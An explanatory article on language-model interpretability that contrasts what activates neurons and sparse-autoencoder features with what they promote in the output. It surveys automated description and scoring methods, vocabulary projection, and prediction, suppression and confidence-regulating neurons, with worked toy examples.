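# Input-side and output-side descriptions of language model neurons

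## What does a neuron read, and what does it write?

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are neural networks that predict how a text continues. A small model contains tens of thousands of neurons and a larger one hundreds of thousands. For every piece of text, each neuron produces one number, called its activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out how these networks arrive at their outputs, in part by describing in words what each neuron does. An input-side description names the text on which the activation is high, for instance "mentions of elections and other events". An output-side description says how a high activation changes the model's predictions, for instance "makes words for periods of time more likely". Both examples are correct descriptions of the same unit.

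### From text to prediction

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as a stored vector for the token, and each layer then computes something from it and adds the result back in. An addition can cancel what an earlier one put there.

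Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information between tokens, so the vector at "war" can carry information about the words before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, which many papers call the "feed-forward layer") then processes each token's vector separately. The neurons are in the MLP, and that same GPT-2 has 3,072 of them per layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, which is the dot product of the stream and that token's vector. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and it is large when the vectors point the same way. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

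If a component adds a vector to the final residual stream, each token's logit changes by the dot product of that vector with the token's unembedding vector, regardless of what else is in the stream.

### A neuron as two sets of weights

A plain neuron has a vector of input weights, $w_{in}$, and a vector of output weights, $w_{out}$, each as long as the residual stream $x$. Leaving out a constant that many models add (the bias), it computes

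$$a = f(w_{in} \cdot x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + a\,w_{out}.$$

The dot product measures how much of the direction $w_{in}$ the stream contains. The function $f$ is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, or a smoothed version of it. Its output is the activation $a$. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by $a$ and adds the result to the stream. Researchers, including Gerstner and Schütze (2025) in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, say that the neuron "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, as shorthand for the dot product and the addition.

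The activation, a single number, is all that passes from the neuron's input side to its output side. The formula does not require $w_{out}$ to resemble $w_{in}$, or to have any connection with it that a person would recognise. Training sets both, so any relation between them comes from training.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens (trade, price, war) and a residual stream with three entries. Its unembedding is the identity matrix, so the entries of the stream are the logits, and we ignore layer normalisation, which rescales the stream in real models. The stream is (2, 1, 0) when it reaches the last MLP, which has one ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0) and output weights (0, 0, 1.5). The neuron's activation is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 2, so it adds 2 × (0, 0, 1.5) = (0, 0, 3) to the stream, which becomes (2, 1, 3).

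| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trade | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| price | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| war | 0 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The neuron did not change the logit of "trade", but the probability of "trade" fell by more than half because the neuron raised some other tokens' logits and probabilities must sum to one.

Someone who ran this model on a lot of text and collected the places where the neuron was most active would call it a trade neuron, while someone who looked at what it adds would call it a war neuron. Both are right, because "fires on trade" describes the input weights (1, 0, 0) and "promotes war" describes the output weights (0, 0, 1.5). If the output weights were (0, 1.5, 0) instead, the neuron would promote "price" but would still fire on trade.

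Real models have units like this. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) opens with a feature, the paper's term for any unit inside a model, including a neuron, that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but amplifies the concept of war. The two halves together describe the feature better than either alone, since it promotes "war" in the settings where English speakers talk of a trade war, a bidding war or a culture war. An explainer given only the activating sentences would have no reason to mention war. This one hand-picked example shows that such units exist, but not how common they are.

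### Gated neurons and negative activations

Most recent open models do not use the plain neuron. OLMo, Llama and Gemma use gated ones, which have two vectors on the input side: the linear input weights $w_{in}$ and the gate weights $w_{gate}$. For the variant in Llama and OLMo, called SwiGLU, the activation is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

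and the neuron adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the stream as before. Swish behaves much like ReLU. It is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative, with a shallow dip below zero in between. Gemma's variant replaces Swish with another smooth function of the same general shape.

The second factor, $w_{in} \cdot x$, has no lower bound, so the activation of a gated neuron can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output weights. The same neuron can therefore promote a word in one text and suppress it in another. Suppose the toy neuron has gate weights (1, 0, 0), linear input weights (0, 1, 0), and the same output weights as before, (0, 0, 1.5). On the stream (2, 1, 0), the gate gives Swish(2) ≈ 1.76 and the other factor is 1, so the activation is 1.76. The logit of "war" rises by 2.64 and its probability rises from 0.09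 to 0.58. On the stream (2, −1, 0), the gate value is the same but the other factor is −1, so the activation is −1.76. The logit of "war" falls by 2.64 and its probability falls from 0.11 to 0.01.

The dip in Swish can have the same effect, though more weakly. Gerstner and Schütze point out that when the input's component along the gate direction is slightly negative, the gate's value is too, which flips the sign of the neuron's behaviour. They found clear cases where the common practice of treating Swish as ReLU fails. They also note that reversing the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ flips the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

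Because of the symmetry, a positive activation in a gated neuron has no meaning until one knows which way the output weights point. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the usual convention that a neuron fires when its activation is positive. That convention fits a ReLU neuron, but for a gated neuron it would leave out the texts on which the activation is strongly negative. A full description of a gated neuron has to cover both ends of the activation range, stating what the neuron promotes at one end and suppresses at the other.

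### Keys and values

Treating a neuron as a pair of input and output weights goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). A key-value memory compares a query with every stored key and returns a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match. Earlier researchers had noticed that an MLP has almost the same formula. Each neuron's input weights are a key, its output weights are the corresponding value, and its activation is the strength of the match. The one formal difference is that the match strengths in an MLP don't have to sum to one, as they do in a key-value memory.

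Geva and colleagues described neurons from the input side by hand. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled ten neurons from each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most, and asked graduate students in language processing to find patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One neuron in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, the patterns were more often about topic, and a neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

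For the output side, they multiplied each value by the output embedding, a step later called vocabulary projection. They then checked whether the value's top-ranked token was the token that came next in the text that activated the key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened, but from layer 11 on the agreement rose, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. The two sides of an upper-layer neuron in this model therefore do tend to be related, with the key matching a context and the value promoting the token that follows. For instance, a neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" came next in 92% of the fifty texts that activated it most strongly, as in "owing in large part".

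But 3.5% is still small. The test is strict because it requires one exact word out of about 270,000, and a value could consistently favour sensible continuations without passing it. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may not work in the same vector space as the output, so that projecting them straight onto the vocabulary gives nonsense. A lower neuron's output also passes through many later layers, any of which can change it. This did not affect the toy neuron, which was in the last layer.

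Neurons also act together. In that model, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so each update combined hundreds of values. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it.

The output half got its full treatment two years later, from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They write the whole MLP output as a sum over neurons of activation times output weights, and then ask what one term of the sum does to one token. If $e_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, then adding $a\,w_{out}$ multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by

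$$\exp(a \; e_w \cdot w_{out}).$$

The exponent has two factors. The dot product $e_w \cdot w_{out}$ depends only on the weights, so each neuron has one fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary. The activation $a$ depends on the text and is the same for every token in the vocabulary. In the toy case, the dot product for "war" is 1.5 and the activation is 2, so the neuron multiplies the weight of "war" by $e^3$, about 20, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In this picture, the text changes the strength of a neuron's effect but not its ranking of words, except that a negative activation reverses the ranking. This is why one can study the two sides separately, and why knowing one tells us so little about the other.

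The key-value account is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum, restores the bias terms, and compares the MLP's own memories with sparse autoencoder features, which had largely replaced them as the unit of analysis.

### Features of sparse autoencoders

Neurons are hard to describe because a single neuron often activates on several kinds of text that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons.

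A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors out of a long list of directions, using only a few of them at any one token. An SAE feature is one direction from that list, and its activation is the amount of it that the autoencoder uses. In Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3*, an interpretability company's account of its work on a Llama model, the formulas are

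$$h = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec},$$

where $x$ is the model's vector (there, the residual stream at layer 19), $h$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The shape is that of an MLP. Each feature has a row of $W_{enc}$ that sets its activation, which plays the part of the input weights, and a column of $W_{dec}$ that the activation scales, which plays the part of the output weights. So the question about two sides carries over unchanged. One difference is worth keeping in mind, though. The neurons are part of the model, and the autoencoder is an instrument that somebody attached afterwards, so a feature's effect on the output is really the effect of having more or less of that direction in the model's own vector.

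The unit from the opening paragraph is one of these, feature 5635 of an SAE trained on the MLP in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The blog version of the Gur-Arieh paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, lists the words that activate it most: "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". Its output direction most strongly promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The feature responds to an event and promotes the word for the period of time that goes with it, as in "election year" or "inauguration day". A language model given only the activating text labelled the feature "References to political events and milestones", which describes the input side fairly well, except for "funeral", but leaves out the time words.

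### Watching a model and changing it

Steering means raising or lowering an activation while the model runs in order to change its output. Ablation means setting an activation to zero, or to its average, to see what the model loses. Ablating the toy neuron lowers "war" from 0.67 back to 0.09.

Someone who wants to monitor a model needs the input-side description. For example, a company that wants a warning whenever a user asks its model for something dangerous needs a unit that is active on dangerous requests and inactive otherwise, regardless of how the unit affects the output. The output-side description is the useful one for changing a model, because steering sets the activation by hand and the input weights then have no effect on the result. On a text with no mention of trade, where the stream is (0, 1, 0), the toy neuron's activation is zero. Setting it to 2 raises the probability of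 "war" from 0.21 to 0.84, although the input-side label "trade" would suggest more talk of trade.

Confusing what a feature responds to with what it does could make a model less safe. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the hypothetical example of a feature that activates on dangerous requests ("please tell me how to build a bomb") and promotes refusal. An engineer who had only the input-side label, "dangerous requests", might well turn the feature off to make the model safer, and so remove part of what makes it refuse.

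People often use one label for both purposes. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used activating text to build descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and offered them for both querying the model's internal state and steering it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output-side descriptions generally worked better for steering.

In an early steering experiment from the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues chose neurons by their output to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. They ignored what activated the neurons and searched for output vectors whose top tokens formed a coherent set of harmless words, such as "safe" and "thank", which took them under five minutes. Then they fixed the activations of ten such neurons at 3, a high value for that model, and ran it on 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The share of toxic continuations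 fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, compared with 46.9% when they banned a list of words instead. The text became somewhat less fluent, as the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. They also tried ten vectors picked by running the top tokens through an automatic toxicity grader, and these lowered the share only to 52.7%. The first set promoted something recognisable, namely safety, while the second was merely inoffensive. Both sets were chosen by output, so that method doesn't guarantee a strong effect.

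## How are descriptions made from the text that activates a neuron?

Geva and colleagues had graduate students describe what activates each of 160 neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model instead. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and then grade the descriptions. Most later work on neurons and SAE features follows the same steps.

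### The explainer and the simulator

The first step is to run a lot of text through the model and record every neuron's activation at every token. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team used 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data and kept the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. The exact numbers are uncertain, because *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. The excerpts kept for each neuron are its activating examples.

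GPT-4, as the explainer model, then read the activating examples as a long list with one token per line, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what they had in common. Lee and colleagues found this format wasteful and hard for a human to follow. They gave the explainer the plain text plus a list of the most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. This raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, but made no significant difference with GPT-4. Both formats show only where the activation was high. A different technique, input attribution, traces the activation back through the model to find which earlier words produced it.

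To grade a description, a second model, the simulator, receives the description and some new text without the activations, and predicts an activation between 0 and 10 for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}},$$

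where the bars mark averages. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the description is "deadlines for submissions", and the numbers (invented here) come out as follows.

| Word | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 0 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 |
| due | 8 | 4 |
| September | 8 | 10 |
| 1st | 4 | 6 |

Both columns average 4. The top of the fraction is 16 + 16 + 0 + 24 + 0 = 56 and the bottom is √64 × √72 ≈ 67.9, so the score is 0.82. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

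Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample of excerpts contains too few activations to give a useful correlation. Researchers therefore usually score descriptions on a mix of excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and excerpts picked at random, which is called top-and-random scoring.

The descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons had an average score of 0.151. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter summary under the same title, reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored badly and that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had a description scoring at least 0.8. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples, and to revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them, raised scores somewhat.

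### Every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory Transluce scaled the method to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their corpus combined a million chat conversations with ten billion tokens of web text. Llama's neurons are gated and can have strongly negative activations, so the team collected activating examples and wrote a description separately for each end of the range. The two ends are sometimes related. For example, one neuron is most positive on mentions of the east, such as "Eastern" and "east coast", and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

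Their largest improvement came from writing many descriptions per neuron and keeping the one that scored best. One neuron in the last layer had activating examples that included a notice to shareholders in capital letters and sentences in Russian and Italian. Five descriptions of it scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A lower-scoring one was mentions of stability and reliability, which a person skimming the examples might easily have believed.

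Scoring dozens of attempts for each neuron with GPT-4 would have cost too much. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself as a simulator, training it to output a neuron's activation at each token directly. They scored each attempt on 25 excerpts that the explainer had not seen, of which 20 were strongly activating and 5 random. They also improved the explainer in stages:

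1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned it on the best ones.
2. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions for each end of every neuron in the model. The best of these make up the public database.
3. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the database entries for 8,000 neurons. This small explainer scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o-mini that had taught it.

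The bill for the database was about $21,000, or under five cents a neuron.

Choi and colleagues also had one author write descriptions by hand for 100 random neurons, with access to the simulator's scores, at about 3.6 minutes each. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with no special training, acted as the simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the averages dropped to 0.38 and 0.34. The scores therefore depend on the simulator as well as the description, and 0.61 is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.151, which came from a different simulator, a different model and different text. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may pick up links between wordings and activations that no human reader would see. Feldhus and Kopf have a similar worry about the whole approach, since a high score could reflect the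 simulator's own skill at matching patterns. However, Atkinson and Feucht note that OpenAI found that people also prefer the higher-scoring descriptions.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, proposed two scores that need only yes-or-no answers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on SAE features by some of the same researchers, developed these scores further.

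In detection, a language model reads a description and a few texts and predicts which of the texts activate the feature. EleutherAI's example is a feature that activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". A scorer that follows instructions perfectly would answer as follows for two flawed descriptions of this feature.

| Text | Is the feature active? | Answer given "the word 'stop'" | Answer given "'stop' after 'don't'" |
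|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the car | yes | yes | yes |
| The rain won't stop | yes | yes | no |
| We met at the bus stop | no | yes | no |
| Lunch is at noon | no | no | no |

The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts and the share of non-activating texts that the scorer gets right. With the first description, which is too broad, the scorer gets both activating texts and one of the two others right, for a score of 0.75. With the second, which is too narrow, it gets one activating text and both of the others right, which also gives 0.75. If we replace the bus stop text with a random sentence about something else, the broad description gets a perfect 1. Random sentences rarely contain near misses, so detection can score broad descriptions too highly, and so can simulation.

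In fuzzing, the scorer sees only texts that activate the feature, each with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are in the right place. For example, the mark is correct in "Please don't «stop» the car" and wrong in "The rain «won't» stop". Given the description "the word 'stop'", the scorer judges both correctly, so this description scores 1 on fuzzing, although it scored 0.75 on detection. A description such as "sentences about things that go on" picks out the right texts but gives the scorer no reason to reject the mark on "won't". Paulo and colleagues recommend using the two scores together for this reason.

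Simulation took about 24,000 tokens of prompt for five texts, while detection and fuzzing each took under 800. At mid-2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o-mini would have cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by either detection or fuzzing. On SAE features of GPT-2, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a decent correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. In these first fuzzing tests, however, the scorer, Llama-3 70B, mostly recognised correct marks but was very poor at spotting wrong ones. EleutherAI also gave a model a feature's description and asked it to write ten sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the sentences did not activate it.

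### What a perfect score leaves open

All of these scores use some text, the description, and the unit's activations on the text. Simulation correlates predicted activations with real ones. Detection checks a guess about whether the activation is above zero anywhere in a text, and fuzzing checks a guess about whether it is high at the marked tokens. Two more scores from Paulo and colleagues distinguish activating texts from the rest, one by how much the description helps a model predict activating text and the other by how similar the description is to the text. Their remaining score is output-side because it compares the description with text that the model writes while the researchers change the feature's activation.

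The formula for a plain neuron's activation, $a = f(w_{in} \cdot x)$, does not contain the output weights $w_{out}$, and neither does the gated version. Replacing $w_{out}$ with any other vector would therefore not change any score based on activations alone. The toy neuron gets a perfect score for the description "the word 'trade'" whether it promotes "war", promotes "price" or suppresses "war". Likewise, replacing an SAE feature's column of $W_{dec}$ would not change any score based on its activations alone.

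In a more realistic example from OpenAI, a neuron that activates on full stops could be raising the odds that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The description "activates on full stops" would be equally correct for both.

Bills and colleagues did propose one score that looks at the model's output. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's predictions move:

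$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ denotes the model's normal predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ the simulated activations of neuron $n$, $\mu$ the neuron's average activation, and JSD the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The neuron's output weights now affect the score, because they determine how much a wrong activation changes the model's predictions. But the description still affects the score only through $s(x)$. If the simulated activations equal the real ones, the score is 1, even if the description omits what the neuron does. The team mostly used correlation instead, because it took less compute and tracked this score reasonably well.

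Only an experiment can show whether these descriptions also predict what happens when someone changes the neuron. An early one, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found little to no causal effect even for the descriptions OpenAI was most confident in.

### The limits of activating text

Even if we care only about the input side, the method has problems. The most basic is that a description cannot go beyond the concepts that happen to occur in the corpus, which Feldhus and Kopf, citing a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, call an interpretability illusion. Choi and colleagues had reason to include chats in their corpus, because for 109 neurons at least one attempted description mentioned the special markers that a chat model uses to structure a conversation, and some of these markers never occur in ordinary web pages.

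Some units don't activate on the corpus at all. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens, through an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When they used pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share was 1%, even in short pieces. So most of the features that never fired in the first test do fire on longer or different text. An explainer that relies on activating text can't describe a feature that never fires, but the feature's output weights can still be examined.

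The reliance on the strongest activations is harder to fix. The OpenAI team found that an explainer does better with strongly activating excerpts than with random ones, and nearly everybody has since started with the strongest. Top-and-random scoring has the same bias because it draws its activating excerpts from the strongest activations too. When EleutherAI tested descriptions of GPT-2 SAE features over the whole range of activations, those written from the top examples alone did worse than those written from examples across the range. But Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly from every tenth of the range sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be meaningful. Relying on strong activations also caused a practical problem for Choi and colleagues, because the neurons behind a behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes had activations below the range they had described.

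The last problem is that many neurons have several unrelated triggers. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were also active on text unrelated to the Bible. Bills and colleagues had already searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe than single neurons. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, the combinations they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons.

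In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give a single neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions from the activating examples and then splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and each group counts as one meaning of the neuron. GPT-4o then rewrites one description per group for up to five rounds, each time using the earlier versions and their simulation scores. They ran this method on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models and found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

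The rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer Liu and colleagues tried. In layer 5 of Llama, it went from 0.453 to 0.508. But the only baseline is NeuronScope without the rewriting step, so these measurements don't establish that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one good one. The counts also deserve caution, because Liu and colleagues picked the neurons that activate most often, which may well have more triggers than the typical neuron, and because the clustering compares only the wording of conditions, not the activations.

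Their examples make me doubt the counts further. Of the six final descriptions for one Llama neuron, three concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in code, while an early observation that the neuron responds to words like "Calculate" is missing. Liu and colleagues also described another neuron by Transluce's older method, which produced a single description that lists American towns such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater and links them to universities. NeuronScope's three meanings for the same neuron are the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and any town in the world. The third includes the other two, and the Transluce description is arguably more informative than all three.

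NeuronScope also describes only the input side. Its instructions to GPT-4o require every condition to contain "This neuron activates when" or "This neuron fires when", so the conditions don't cover what the neuron promotes.

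## What can be read from a neuron's weights alone?

An explainer that works from activating text never receives the neuron's output weights, but a researcher can examine them in the model's files without running the model on any text.

### Vocabulary projection

The standard way to read output weights is to treat them as if they were a whole residual stream and compute which tokens that stream would favour. Geva and colleagues judged the resulting lists of tokens by eye. Gur-Arieh and colleagues automated the method in four steps:

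1. Take the vector $v$ that the unit adds to the residual stream. For a neuron this is $w_{out}$, and for an SAE feature it is a column of $W_{dec}$.
2. Apply the model's final layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned constant.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding $W_U$, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary:

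$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

4. Sort the tokens by their numbers, and give the 50 highest and the 50 lowest to an explainer model (here GPT-4o mini), which writes the description.

The toy neuron had output weights (0, 0, 1.5). Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so normalisation without the learned constants gives (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). The toy unembedding leaves this unchanged, so "war" ranks first. Only the ranking matters here, since the numbers in $w$ are not the actual changes in the logits. In the real model, normalisation acts on the whole stream, and the neuron's vector is only one part of that.

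The method takes one matrix multiplication per unit, or about 39 million multiplications in the 12-layer GPT-2. This is roughly a third of the work of running the model on a single token. By comparison, Gerstner and Schütze needed about 25 hours on one GPU to search only 20 million tokens of text for the strongest activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

For feature 5635, which promotes "week" and "year" after words like "Election", GPT-4o mini described the projected tokens as concepts related to measuring time, and added that the feature probably relates to scheduling or planning events. The tokens do relate to measuring time, but the added claim is a guess, because the list contains no information about the contexts in which the feature is active.

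Projection can also help find inputs that activate features that never fire on the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and wrote prompts for each one, using tokens and descriptions from vocabulary projection and from a related method that amplifies the feature. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features from SAEs trained on the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. For 73% of the activated features, a prompt containing only the beginning-of-text token and one token from the lists was enough. A feature's output side can therefore provide clues about its input side, though with up to 1,600 prompts per feature, some of these activations may be due to chance.

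### When the activation is negative

An SAE feature with a ReLU never has a negative activation, so the tokens at the top of its list are always the ones it promotes. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list and suppresses those at the top.

Neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B has "when" at the bottom of its token list. In Gerstner and Schütze's sample of text, its activation ranged from −6.14 to 2.67. Negative activations promote the tokens at the bottom of the list, so the neuron's strongest effect is to promote "when". An explainer that took the bottom tokens to be the suppressed ones would describe this neuron backwards.

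The weights allow a guess at the usual sign of a neuron's activation. When the residual stream opens the gate, the other factor will usually be positive if the gate weights and the linear input weights point in similar directions, and negative if they point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze used this rule for lack of a better one, but did not think it very trustworthy. In neuron 9634 of layer 31, the two vectors point in clearly opposite directions (cosine −0.72), yet the neuron often activates positively. The weights give both lists, but one has to run the model on text to learn which list applies and when.

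### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Many token lists show no clear pattern. To find those that do, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the shape of the whole distribution of effects instead of reading the tokens. They studied five copies of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers), each trained from different random starting weights, and relied mainly on three statistics of $W_U w_{out}$. Variance is large when the neuron moves many logits a lot. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, is large when a few tokens lie far from all the others. Skew is positive if those outliers are on the high side and negative if they are on the low side.

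For example, take a vocabulary of ten tokens (the effects are invented):

| Effect on the ten tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Kind of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one at +3, nine at 0 | 0.81 | 2.7 | 8.1 | prediction |
| one at −3, nine at 0 | 0.81 | −2.7 | 8.1 | suppression |
| five at +1.5, five at −1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 1 | partition |

A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and barely changes the others. One in GPT-2 Medium promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, for instance tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing all others.

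Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the network, then the mix shifts suddenly to suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies, and Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same thing in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their results refine the 2022 claim by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts, since late layers evidently also suppress many concepts.

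Suppression neurons show how the input-side and output-side descriptions of a neuron can differ. They activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that makes years less likely therefore fires mostly just before years, and an explainer given its activating text would probably describe it as predicting them. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons for the same set together give the model a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could. That is a conjecture about when the neurons fire, so it can't be settled from the weights alone.

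The number of neurons with a clear role depends on the cutoff. Gerstner and Schütze applied these definitions to OLMo-7B with a very strict cutoff for kurtosis and found 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons among 352,256, mostly in the final layers. They fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance. They assigned no role to more than 99% of the neurons.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

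Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with the 15th largest weights in the model and the smallest variance in its effect on the logits. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so they should shrink if they do nothing. Gurnee and colleagues named such neurons entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later explained what they do.

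A neuron can change the model's confidence through the final normalisation even when vocabulary projection shows no effect. Suppose the toy model's stream has a fourth entry that the unembedding ignores, and that normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square, as in Llama. Dividing the stream (2, 1, 0, 0) by 1.12 gives logits of 1.79, 0.89 and 0, and probabilities of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11 for "trade", "price" and "war". If a neuron adds (0, 0, 0, 4), the root mean square rises to 2.29, the logits shrink to 0.87, 0.44 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.48, 0.31 and 0.20. The tokens keep the same order, but the model is less confident. Vocabulary projection of this neuron's output gives (0, 0, 0) because the unembedding ignores the fourth entry.

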